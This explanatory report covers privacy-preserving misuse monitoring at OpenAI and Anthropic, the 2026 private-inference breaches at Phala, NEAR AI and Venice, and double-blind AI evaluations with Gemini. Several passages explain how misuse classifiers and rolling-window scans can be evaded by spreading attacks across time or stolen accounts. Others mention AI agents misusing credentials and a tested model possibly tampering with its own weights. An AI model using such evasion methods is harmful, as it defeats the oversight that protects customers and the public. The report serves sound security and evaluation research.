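According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the customer's alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security staff can look up the conversations in their own storage. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Those customers have less reason to worry about Anthropic's staff, but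 they must trust the cloud company with both the storage and the scan.

"Zero data retention" used to mean that nobody kept the conversations for safety monitoring. Under both new systems, it means only that the developer keeps none, and the customer has to store them so that the developer's software can search them. A hospital or law firm that wanted no record at all is worse off, because thieves can steal the record from its cloud account.

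The new arrangements also cover only organisations. OpenAI's does not cover its consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic's June rule still applied to non-enterprise users of its Mythos-class models, according to Pragya's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

### What an outsider can inspect

Apple has gone furthest in opening its system to outsiders. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, and promised to publish the software image of every production release. Apple's devices send these requests only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, so researchers can look for flaws in the same software that processes users' requests.

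Google's Private AI Compute also uses enclaves, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open system of this kind, describes Google's privacy claims as difficult to verify. The code is closed, and Google provides no compiled program for outsiders to examine, so attestation is much less useful to them.

Even a fully published system would give users a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. As *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues, users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

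Anthropic's business customers control the storage, the keys and the access records, so they can check who has opened their data. They could see from those records that the monitoring software read a conversation, but not what it looked for. Customers of OpenAI's Private Inference are supposed to be able to verify the protected environment, but at the end of November OpenAI had not published enough for an outsider to judge how much that verification covers.

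### Checking use without seeing it

Both misuse systems are a form of verification. The developer wants to learn only whether the customer's traffic contains misuse, without seeing the traffic. Similarly, in the test with 1,000 secret questions, the two sides want a score without exchanging their secrets.

The signal can be very small. With a hypothetical 16 categories and four severity levels, each OpenAI alert would have 64 possible values and carry 6 bits of information, less than the 10 bits in a total score out of 1,000. Many alerts about one customer would carry more information in total, but they still couldn't reproduce a confidential contract.

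The developer writes the classifier and so decides what those few bits mean. If a developer changed its classifier to flag any conversation about a rival's product, the alerts would look the same but would give the developer information about its customers' business plans. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done anything like this, but a customer who can't inspect the classifier has to take the developer's word that it flags only misuse.

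If the developer published the classifier, attackers could rewrite their requests until it let them through. The developer therefore needs to keep the classifier private while customers keep their conversations private, so tools like those used in mutually private evaluation could help. The developer could publish a commitment to the classifier and run it in an enclave, whose attestation would show that the same version had scanned everyone's data. An independent evaluator could then test that version for missed attacks and improper flags. Neither company's announcement offers customers such a check.

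The customer controls the records, so the developer also has to worry that a customer planning an attack might try to delete or change a conversation before the scan. The developer could detect missing or altered records without storing any text by keeping a cryptographic commitment to each conversation and having the scanner compare the stored text with it. The announcements don't describe a safeguard like this either, although the developers may have one.

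Who is responsible for the misuse also matters. Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, and both companies worry about agents that exceed their instructions. In those cases the customer is a victim and has good reason to investigate an alert. If the customer is the attacker, sending it the details is useless or harmful, and the developer has to decide what to do from its own alert, which contains much less detail.

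### False alarms and appeals

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. A bank's staff and agents might have a million conversations a month, ten of which belong to attacks. A classifier that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% would be real.

Someone has to read the flagged conversations to find the nine. Anthropic agrees that human review is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Its customers did not object to human review, but they wanted it done by their own employees, who already have permission to see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. That is reasonable for a large bank, but a smaller company may not have enough people.

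Appeals are harder when the developer acts on an alert. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* said that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI says customers can investigate using their own records and may share relevant information if they want to appeal. Sharing is voluntary, but a customer that has lost access to a model may feel it has little choice. A law firm might be unable to share the conversation that would clear it, because the conversation belongs to its client.

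A misuse classifier is especially likely to flag evaluators, and a good one should, because a thousand secret questions about weapons or cyberattacks look very much like misuse. The developer would then learn what kind of test was under way. It could ask to see the questions before restoring access, or move the evaluator to a setting that lets the developer's staff read flagged text. An evaluator that wants to keep its questions private would need to agree on an exemption with the developer in advance, and the developer would need some assurance that nobody could use it for a real attack.

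### What the developer gives up

How much a developer loses by switching to Private Safety Processing depends on what it used before. Under ordinary zero retention, OpenAI staff couldn't read flagged conversations either, and the software could examine only one interaction at a time, so Private Safety Processing should catch more. But a developer gives up several useful things if it previously kept 30 days of logs that its own investigators could open.

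The developer cannot confirm an attack for itself, so it may punish an innocent customer or act too late against a guilty one. It also has fewer real examples to learn from. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not use the stored conversations to train its models or its classifiers. If attackers find a new method that the classifier misses, the developer may not hear about it unless a customer notices and reports it.

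Attacks that involve many organisations may be the hardest to follow. In September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An attacker could spread similar work over accounts stolen from several businesses, each with its own storage and keys. The software might then find only a harmless-looking fragment at each business. Both companies say they want to detect coordination across accounts, but their announcements don't explain how they would combine evidence from different customers.

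The system may also miss misuse spread over a long period, because Anthropic's software examines a "rolling window" of traffic. As of September, the company had not disclosed the window's length. Conversations may stay in storage for 30 days, but a scan may not cover all 30. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the length secret, since an attacker who knew it could spread the steps of an attack further apart. The secrecy also makes the system harder for customers to assess.

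OpenAI holds that safety and privacy need not be traded against each other. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve both. That is plausible for routine detection, where a program already does most of the reading. It's less convincing for investigating a new kind of attack, when people may not yet know what the program should look for.

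### The exception for child abuse images

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI lets people look at customers' content for this purpose. It scans images and files when customers upload them. If its classifier flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even if the customer has Zero Data Retention or Private Retention.

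Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a narrower check. The company compares hashes of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known abuse material. Hash matching is unlikely to expose an innocent picture, but it can find only images that somebody has already identified. OpenAI's classifier can also flag new images, but it will sometimes be wrong. If a hospital uploads a clinical photograph of a child, OpenAI could therefore keep it and have a reviewer look at it, despite a contract that otherwise keeps OpenAI's staff away from the hospital's data.

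## What attestation did not cover in the incidents of November 2026

Smaller companies were selling private inference before OpenAI began testing it. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer access to openly published models and use enclaves to stand out from their competitors. In November 2026 it emerged that attackers had broken into servers at Phala and NEAR AI, and a researcher reported a flaw in Venice's encryption. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reconstructs the three cases from company reports and public code. None involved breaking the chips. The models were already public, so the secrets at risk were the customers' conversations, which are equivalent to an evaluator's 1,000 questions.

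### Phala: a server in developer mode

Researchers at the security company Dragos exposed the breach at Phala by planting bait in prompts. From July to November, they sent AI providers about two million prompts containing web links and passwords that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data leaked from at least three providers, and that thieves tried some of the planted credentials within hours.

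The prompts went through OpenRouter, which gives developers one account for hundreds of models and passes each request to a company that runs the model. OpenRouter responded by cutting off three providers. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. Miller's list of the providers differs from the one in ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, but both include Phala.

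Phala disclosed that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Phala runs all its inference in enclaves, so the prompts should have been unreadable, but this server was running in a developer bypass mode, a setting for testing software without the full protection. The attacker got into Phala's systems through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller thinks a properly used enclave should have stopped the attack.

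Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned that Phala's customer traffic was passing through software in a bypass mode. Miller also runs a public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, which tests providers' attestation every day. On 5 May it showed that every Phala model offered through RedPill was starting from a development version of the operating system, which let the operator install a key for logging in as administrator. Phala could have fixed this by switching to the production version. The attestation evidence had therefore revealed a serious weakness five months before the October attack, though perhaps not the one the attacker used, and customers kept sending prompts.

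Phala lost most of its business because of the breach. In the month before 11 November, OpenRouter sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. Phala's *Private Inference* page gives 648,000 tokens for 11 November, and Miller found no traffic after that date. In late November, Phala still listed OpenRouter as a live partner on the page and promised "no host root", meaning that the host has no administrator access.

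One of the three providers removed used enclaves, although such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Three removals are too few to judge enclaves by, and two other companies disclosed failures that enclaves could have prevented. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of customers' prompts. Novita admitted that it had been sending some requests to another company's servers since May. Attested software that stored nothing and sent prompts only to approved machines should have prevented both leaks.

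An earlier incident at Phala also involved the software around its enclaves. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that on 1 June an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud interface to change other customers' protected machines. Phala told those customers to replace the machines and treat the encrypted secrets on them as compromised.

### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the enclave

At NEAR AI the enclave was working, but the software inside it was vulnerable. The company runs its models with SGLang, an open-source serving program whose administrative functions should require a password. NEAR AI had never set one and relied on a proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, to keep outsiders away from those functions. The proxy also had a flaw, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker got past it and ran code on an inference server.

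The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that on 8 November the attacker could have watched the server process customers' requests, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached 18 AI agents, with their chat histories, on an older system that had never been in an enclave. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened users' stored private chats or uploaded files. It acknowledged that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

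An evaluator that checked the attestation that weekend could have found that every measurement matched, and then sent its 1,000 questions to a server that an attacker could read. Measurements record the software a machine loads when it starts, and they don't necessarily change when an attacker takes over a program that is already running.

Serving software was a known weak point. A year earlier, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) described flaws that could let attackers run their own code through several serving programs, including SGLang, vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Some of the programs had the same flaw because their developers had copied code from one another. SGLang's fixes were incomplete at the time, although the flaw behind the NEAR AI breach may have been a different one. Even with an enclave, the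 serving program stays in the trusted computing base, and it is large and changes often.

In May, Miller's dashboard had rated NEAR AI above Phala, partly because NEAR AI recorded each change to its software on a public blockchain. The rating covered only whether the operator could secretly change the software or get into it through a back door, so NEAR AI could deserve its good rating and still be running a program with a serious bug.

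### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice resells access to models that Phala, NEAR AI and others run. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* describes two levels of protection. At the lower level, Venice's servers receive the prompt in readable form and pass it to an enclave. At the higher level, which Venice calls end-to-end encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt and only the enclave should be able to decrypt it.

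The answer must also be encrypted, so the enclave needs a key from the user. In the format Venice uses, this key is sent alongside the encrypted prompt, not inside it, and Venice's server handles it on every request. In November a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could use this to read the answers. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could also recover the rest of the conversation, but did not report that anyone had exploited the weakness.

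Checking the enclave's measurements would not have revealed the problem, because the enclave could run exactly the published code and still encrypt its answer for the wrong person.

Venice's instructions also make it easy to skip the check. The sample code asks Venice's server for an attestation report and accepts it if the server has marked it "verified". The documentation advises customers to examine the evidence themselves in real products, but a programmer who copies the example is still trusting Venice, which attestation is meant to make unnecessary. Even specialist tools had similar gaps. In May, Phala's own verification program was reading signed statements from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures, and Miller's dashboard had the same flaw because it used that program.

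### A longer list from August

Attestation identifies software, but that software may still be unsound, as it was at NEAR AI. Attestation also does not show that the measurements cover every component that handles the data, or that anyone has checked the report. An August 2026 audit of Venice found both gaps in a single service.

The auditor was Juraj Bednar, a Slovak programmer who had written a tool that encrypts prompts on the user's computer before Venice receives them. Bednar explains in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that a prompt passes through several machines. A gateway run by Phala decrypts it and forwards it to a router, which passes it to a machine with GPUs. The user checks only the gateway, whose attested code then checks the router, so the user can in principle trust the router without examining it. Bednar verified the signatures himself as far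 as the router, and they were genuine.

Nobody had measured the software on the last machine, where the model ran, so it could have been logging every prompt. The gateway could install an administrator's login key when it started, and the attestation could not show whether it had. Anyone with such a key could have read the prompts passing through the gateway.

The gateway also compiled its program each time it started, using stored files that nobody had measured. The measurement identified the source code that the gateway was supposed to compile, but not the resulting program. Bednar, posting on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026), called this an "attested recipe, not attested binary". Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system either, because it was another development version and Phala had not published it.

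Perhaps the strangest gap was that, on the route Venice used, the gateway sent prompts to machines that had failed attestation. The software could refuse to forward these prompts, but somebody had turned the refusal off, so the gateway only recorded the failure on a signed receipt. By the time an evaluator could read the receipt, its questions had already reached the unverified machine.

The gateway also did not disclose the nonce it had sent to the next machine, so a user could not confirm that the machine's report was recent. Bednar left the identity of the model's weights off his list, reasoning that a swapped model gives worse answers but leaks nothing. That reasoning is fair for a customer who wants privacy, but an evaluator needs to know which model it has tested.

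Despite these gaps, Bednar concluded that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts", and saw Phala as the company a user had to worry about. KTibow's report undercut that conclusion less than four months later. Bednar's broader judgement was that even incomplete attestation gives a customer more evidence than a promise not to keep logs. That judgement holds up better, since attestation let him find most of these gaps.

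### Volunteers and professionals

Almost everyone who had examined these services was a volunteer. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software, by the company zkSecurity in 2025. It covered dstack, the open-source framework on which Phala and NEAR AI both built their systems. Miller also found no private inference provider that offered a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) for its service.

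The volunteers came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of the service's software since July. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. They missed the flaw in the proxy and did not notice that one of the functions could run code. teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack. NEAR AI could have prevented the breach by setting a password.

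They did worse with Venice. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had covered the flawed code without finding the flaw. The review method may be one reason. Miller explains that reviewers usually start from the attestation evidence and look for ways the host could change what runs without the evidence showing it. This draws their attention to the software inside the enclave, but Venice's problem was a piece of data outside the encryption.

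Meta had WhatsApp's private AI service professionally audited before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks of work and 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on a separate review, with specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI. One serious problem was that users could not be sure an attestation report was fresh.

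Meta has since fixed the flaws that undermined the service's privacy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any unmeasured input to an enclave can become a vulnerability. Professionals might also have missed the Venice flaw, but 28 findings in a well-funded system suggest that the smaller services contain many more flaws than volunteers have reported.

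### When the host is the party under examination

Phala and NEAR AI were victims of the attacks on their servers, and both had good reason to keep intruders out. A developer that runs a mutually private evaluation on its own machines, however, may want to read the questions itself. It could deliberately leave a known flaw in place or a developer mode turned on, and anyone who noticed would have trouble telling this from the kind of carelessness seen in the November incidents.

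Whoever owns the machines can also open them, and research in 2025 showed that physical access can defeat current enclave hardware. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, points to such research and does not claim to have solved the problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products' protections.

That position is defensible when the host is a large cloud company, because an outside attacker would have to get into a guarded building and the company would risk its whole business by spying on one customer. But a developer testing its model in its own data centre already has physical access to the machine and can work on it unobserved for as long as it likes. A customer has the same access when a developer installs secret weights on the customer's machines.

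Bednar thinks a chip manufacturer is very unlikely to help a host cheat by giving it keys to sign false reports, because discovery would destroy the manufacturer's reputation. He doubts that Intel would take that risk for companies as small as Venice or Phala. The argument is weaker for a developer that spends billions of dollars on chips, or for a government with legal power over the manufacturer, though there is no evidence that either has asked for such help.

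### Proposed remedies

The most widely proposed remedy is a public log of the software that a service runs. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the protection either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. A log cannot stop a host from running bad software, but it leaves evidence that the host cannot remove without being noticed. Someone also has to keep the log up to date. Trail of Bits found that entries in Meta's log never expired, which could leave an old, flawed version looking acceptable.

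Reproducible builds complement a log. Trail of Bits listed their absence as a finding against WhatsApp because it made outside review harder. They would also have settled Bednar's doubts about the program that Phala's gateway compiled. They would not have protected NEAR AI, whose code and settings were already public. Publication can even help attackers, who can use it to find a weakness as easily as anyone else.

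Miller's dashboard also checks whether operators give notice before upgrades, so that reviewers have time to examine a new version before it handles anyone's data. But some upgrades are urgent. If NEAR AI had been obliged to wait two weeks before patching SGLang, its servers would have stayed open to attack during that time. The user's software could instead refuse any version that reviewers have not approved, which would let the operator patch at once while cautious users wait. An evaluator could easily wait too, since a test can usually be postponed.

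Bug bounties and professional audits would deal with the shortage of skilled reviewers. Bounties would reward people like KTibow for looking, and audits would cover the dull parts that volunteers skip. NEAR AI has said it will now analyse its serving software and the services around the enclave as rigorously as the enclave itself.

OpenRouter is adopting a different kind of check, in which it will keep using bait like Dragos's to find out where providers send requests. This can catch a leak even if no auditor has thought of its cause. It would be less useful to an evaluator whose main worry is the developer. A thief who finds a password will probably try it, but a developer that wants test questions for training has no reason to, so an unused password would be weak evidence that the developer had not taken the questions.

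None of these measures prevents the owner of a machine from tampering with it. To prevent that, the two sides have to agree on who controls the premises. They could use a data centre that neither owns, or let the evaluator's staff watch the machines during the test. Attestation would then have to show that the enclave is running on one of those machines. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation did not do this, so a genuine AMD chip somewhere else might have passed as one of Meta's. Separating the developer from the host is harder when one company is both, as Google was in the 2026 pilot of double-blind evaluation.

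## The double-blind evaluations of 2024 and 2026

Google's pilot grew out of a 2024 trial in which neither side had a secret to protect. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without sharing it, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In March of that year, *TRUCE* (2024) had already proposed that a model's owner and a benchmark's owner each encrypt their files for an enclave, which would decrypt both, run the test and release the results. OpenMined wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on what such an enclave should run.

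### A rehearsal with public files

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and AISI each set up a Datasite, a server that holds private files and controls what outsiders may do with them. Datasites are part of PySyft, the open-source software that OpenMined has been developing since 2017. GPT-2, an openly published model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's secret tests.

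Each Datasite also offered a mock version of its private file, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write and debug a test without touching the real files. The researcher then submitted the code, along with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions, and people at both organisations read and approved it. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, collected the real files over encrypted connections. It ran the test, sent the result only to the researcher, and shut down.

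The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds (about 4%). People spent the rest of the time agreeing on the test. Real secrets would surely have taken longer to discuss than five public questions. The researchers also wanted to judge the method by how long each organisation needed to get internal approval, but they gave no figure.

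The researcher could see GPT-2's entire architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 was already published, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a secret model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warned that larger models need clusters of GPUs, and that the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak details of the model. Participants had to absorb a lot of technical detail, and they asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates behind it.

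The most important gap in the trial was that nobody had risked anything. A security team can approve a test of GPT-2 on five public questions without deciding whether it trusts the enclave. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed its central goal, which was for two organisations to protect real secrets in this way.

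### When both sides bring secret code

The two millionaires who want to compare their fortunes can both read the comparison program before they use it. Both organisations in the 2024 trial also read the test code. This is often impossible in a real evaluation, because the developer's inference code may reveal how it built the model, and the evaluator's grading code may reveal what it counts as a failure.

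An enclave alone doesn't solve this problem, because attestation can't rule out that code hidden from the evaluator sends every question to the developer.

For the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues kept the mock versions and the joint approval from the earlier trial and added a way to approve code without reading all of it. Suppose the developer wants to hide 300 of the 2,000 lines in its inference code. It blacks out those lines and submits the rest in readable form. If the developer wrote the model in PyTorch or JAX, two open-source machine learning libraries, most of the steps in the hidden lines are calls to published functions that add or multiply arrays of numbers. Everyone in the field uses these functions, so the secret is in how the developer combines them.

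A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed allow-list. No function on the list can use the network or write data where something else might send it out. The evaluator doesn't learn what the 300 lines compute, but it knows that they can't send its questions to the developer. The evaluator can hide parts of its own grading code in the same way.

The two sides need different lists, however. The developer's hidden code must be unable to send anything out, which is a fairly clear property of a function. The evaluator's hidden code returns a result to the evaluator, so it could leak data through that result as well as over the network. A grading program with access to the weights could use ordinary arithmetic to copy some of them into the "score". Trask and colleagues therefore require that the evaluator's functions also leak none of the developer's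 intellectual property, which is much harder to define. It would be safer to give the grading code only the model's answers.

The developer's hidden code could also leak the questions by writing them into the answers, if the developer receives any of the output. The allow-list therefore works only when combined with a decision about who receives what.

Both sides also have to trust PySyft, the software that enforces these rules, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations or isolating it from the server, so a careless approval could give whoever submitted the code control of the whole machine. The pilot used a later version, 0.10.

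### Gemini in the enclave

Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. The company supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The main evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had launched that January. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that maintains benchmarks, supplied the prompts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts.

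Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to work together and gather their material. The developer brings weights and inference code, and the evaluator brings questions and evaluation code.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it with PySyft inside. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
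4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the sides exchange mock versions through the enclave. For a standard language model, it is enough to name the interface.
5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, looks at the result of the allow-list check, and approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

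The secrets are already inside the enclave at step 5, before anyone has approved the code that will use them. Both sides therefore rely on PySyft to leave the files untouched if either refuses approval.

In the pilot, the enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU in confidential mode. Gemini ran in Google's own serving program, which took requests through a channel between programs on the same machine. The machine's operating system came from Confidential Space, a Google product that lets several organisations use an enclave together.

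AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model responds safely to requests about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that no model has processed, and the pilot drew on these. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

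Reserve prompts are limited. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) cites an independent assessment of 26 AI benchmarks, whose median longevity score was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, partly because it can rotate in new prompts. An ordinary API test would have used up the reserve prompts by showing them to Google. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can use the same prompts again.

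AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test and decrypted the responses afterwards. Its own staff graded the responses outside the enclave, which avoided most of the difficulty with secret grading code. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google then received a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small amount of quantitative data.

| Material | Google | AVERI |
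|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplied them | Did not see them |
| Inference code | Supplied it | Could inspect only part of it |
| Prompts | Did not see them | Encrypted and sent them |
| Responses | Did not see them | Decrypted and graded them |
| Findings | Received a confidential report | Wrote the report |

Singapore's institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore. OpenMined reports that in this test, too, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

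Trask and colleagues report no score for Gemini, and AVERI hasn't published one. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure can run from start to finish on a commercial model, but gives outsiders no new information about that model's safety. It also does not establish whether keeping the prompts secret changed the result. AVERI could have investigated this by also running AILuminate's public practice prompts. If Gemini had done much better on those than on equally difficult reserve prompts, contamination would have been a likely explanation.

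### How much depended on Google

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical paper is more careful and lists three weaknesses, all of which concern Google.

The redaction scheme did not cover all of Gemini's code. Full coverage would have required Google to run the model using only layers from open-source libraries, which the team decided was too much engineering for the project. Some of Google's own code therefore stayed in the enclave, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it, although it meant trusting code it could not check, which the allow-list was supposed to make unnecessary.

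AVERI also couldn't rebuild the operating system. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for Confidential Space, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave runs the build Google published, but has to take it partly on trust that the build came from the published source.

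Finally, Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Google was also the developer and the host, so the company being evaluated was vouching for the computing environment in which the evaluation ran.

Google could in principle have defeated the enclave in this pilot without help from Intel or NVIDIA, although Trask and colleagues argue that in general a host and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to do so. It could have added a back door to the operating system, published the altered version's measurement as the expected one, and passed AVERI's check. It could also have had its attestation service approve a machine that was running something else. There is no sign that Google did either, and it had little reason to. It would have risked a scandal to obtain test prompts for a small model whose score nobody planned to publish.

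The pilot is more convincing as protection against accidents. In an ordinary API test, prompts can end up in logs, and someone assembling training data later may not know where they came from. In the enclave, the prompts never pass through the ordinary API, and an engineer would have to extract them deliberately and dishonestly. Since accidental contamination is probably more common than theft, this is a real improvement on a promise not to keep logs, though it does not make the prompts impossible to see.

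Google could fairly easily fix one weakness, which is that it alone checks its own machine. Google Cloud already offers what it calls operator-independent attestation for customers in regulated industries who need a third party to do the checking. According to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), Intel's checking service became generally available for Confidential Space in July, around the time of the pilot. Even with this service, the code would still be unreadable and the builds unrepeatable.

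The paper also speculates that if a very capable model being tested on skills such as hacking tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. That seems too optimistic. In an attack like the one on NEAR AI, someone takes over a running program, and the program's measurements need not change. To halt a misbehaving model, a system would need to keep checking itself while it ran, and the paper describes no mechanism for doing so.

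The paper's 30 authors all belong to organisations that took part in the pilot, and half of them list Google as an affiliation. AVERI accepted the setup, which is some evidence that an outside evaluator found it reasonable. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, although MINT Research notes that AVERI accepts API credits from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind.

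### What the results give away

Even a perfect enclave has to release some information. If the developer receives only the total score on the test with 1,000 secret questions, it learns at most about 10 bits, far too little to reconstruct the questions.

Now suppose the developer may test as many versions of its model as it likes. It submits the normal version, which scores 720, and then a version trained to fail any question mentioning passwords, which scores 705. If the model otherwise behaves the same way in both runs, the developer knows that 15 of the questions the normal version got right mention passwords. By repeating this with other words, it can slowly learn what the test covers. The allow-list wouldn't catch this, because it checks the code, and the change is in the weights.

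The developer could also try to recover the answer key. If the questions are yes-or-no and always come in the same order, a model that answers "yes" to everything gives a baseline score. Changing one answer to "no" moves the score up or down by one, which reveals the correct answer to that question, so about 1,000 runs would reveal the whole key. Changing several answers at once can reduce the number of runs. But a key of 1,000 unpredictable answers contains 1,000 bits, so at 9.97 bits per score the developer needs at least 101 runs.

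An evaluator can prevent most of this by limiting the number of runs and shuffling the questions each time. The evaluator can also round the score. A score rounded to the nearest 10% has 11 possible values and carries about 3.5 bits of information. But an evaluator who rounds too much may be unable to tell whether a new version of the model is safer than the old one.

Full responses carry far more information. A thousand responses of 2,000 characters each are about 2 megabytes, or 16 million bits, although much of that is predictable English. In the pilot, only AVERI received the responses, so Google could not use them to guess the prompts.

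The developer also has a reason to care about the size of the output. If a dishonest evaluator's code could read the model's weights, it could hide them in the results. A model that fills 80 gigabytes contains 640 billion bits. Stealing it would take 64 billion runs if each run returned a 10-bit score, but 40,000 if each returned 16 million bits of text. Neither is practical, but the second is much closer, and even a partial copy of the weights may be worth something.

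Google risked very little by giving AVERI the full responses, because any customer can buy responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Sharing an unreleased model's responses would be riskier, because they would show what the developer had achieved, and a rival could train its own model to imitate them.

In the pilot, AVERI's report to Google deliberately leaked some information about the test prompts. A developer that learns only that its model failed 4% of the prompts about cyberattacks can't do much to fix it. If the evaluator explains that the model gave usable instructions when someone claimed to be a system administrator, the developer can fix the problem, but it also learns what at least one prompt looked like. The evaluator can limit the leak by choosing a few failed prompts to disclose and never using them again. This uses up part of its reserve of prompts, but the reserve is presumably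 there to help make the model safer.

The published description of the pilot also reveals information about the model's size. Google ran the model on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were on the GPU at once, the model probably has fewer than 80 billion weights at one byte each, or 40 billion at two.

### An argument about two labels

The term "double-blind" is open to dispute because it already has a meaning in medicine. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, which keeps their expectations from affecting the results. In the pilot, however, AVERI's staff knew they were grading Gemini's responses, and Google knew that AVERI was testing the model.

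In the pilot, neither side could see the other's property. Calling this "double-blind" may lead readers to think that the graders were impartial by design. Bucknall and colleagues write of "mutual privacy", and *TRUCE* uses "private benchmarking", which both avoid this problem. AVERI could have blinded its graders too, with little extra effort. If it had mixed Gemini's responses with those of two or three other models and removed the labels, the graders wouldn't have known which model they were judging.

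Because the evaluator can't see the weights, it also needs another way to confirm that it is testing the right ones. Trask and colleagues don't describe a commitment or hash that would tie the weights in the enclave to the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers use, so a developer that wanted a good report could have supplied a more cautious version.

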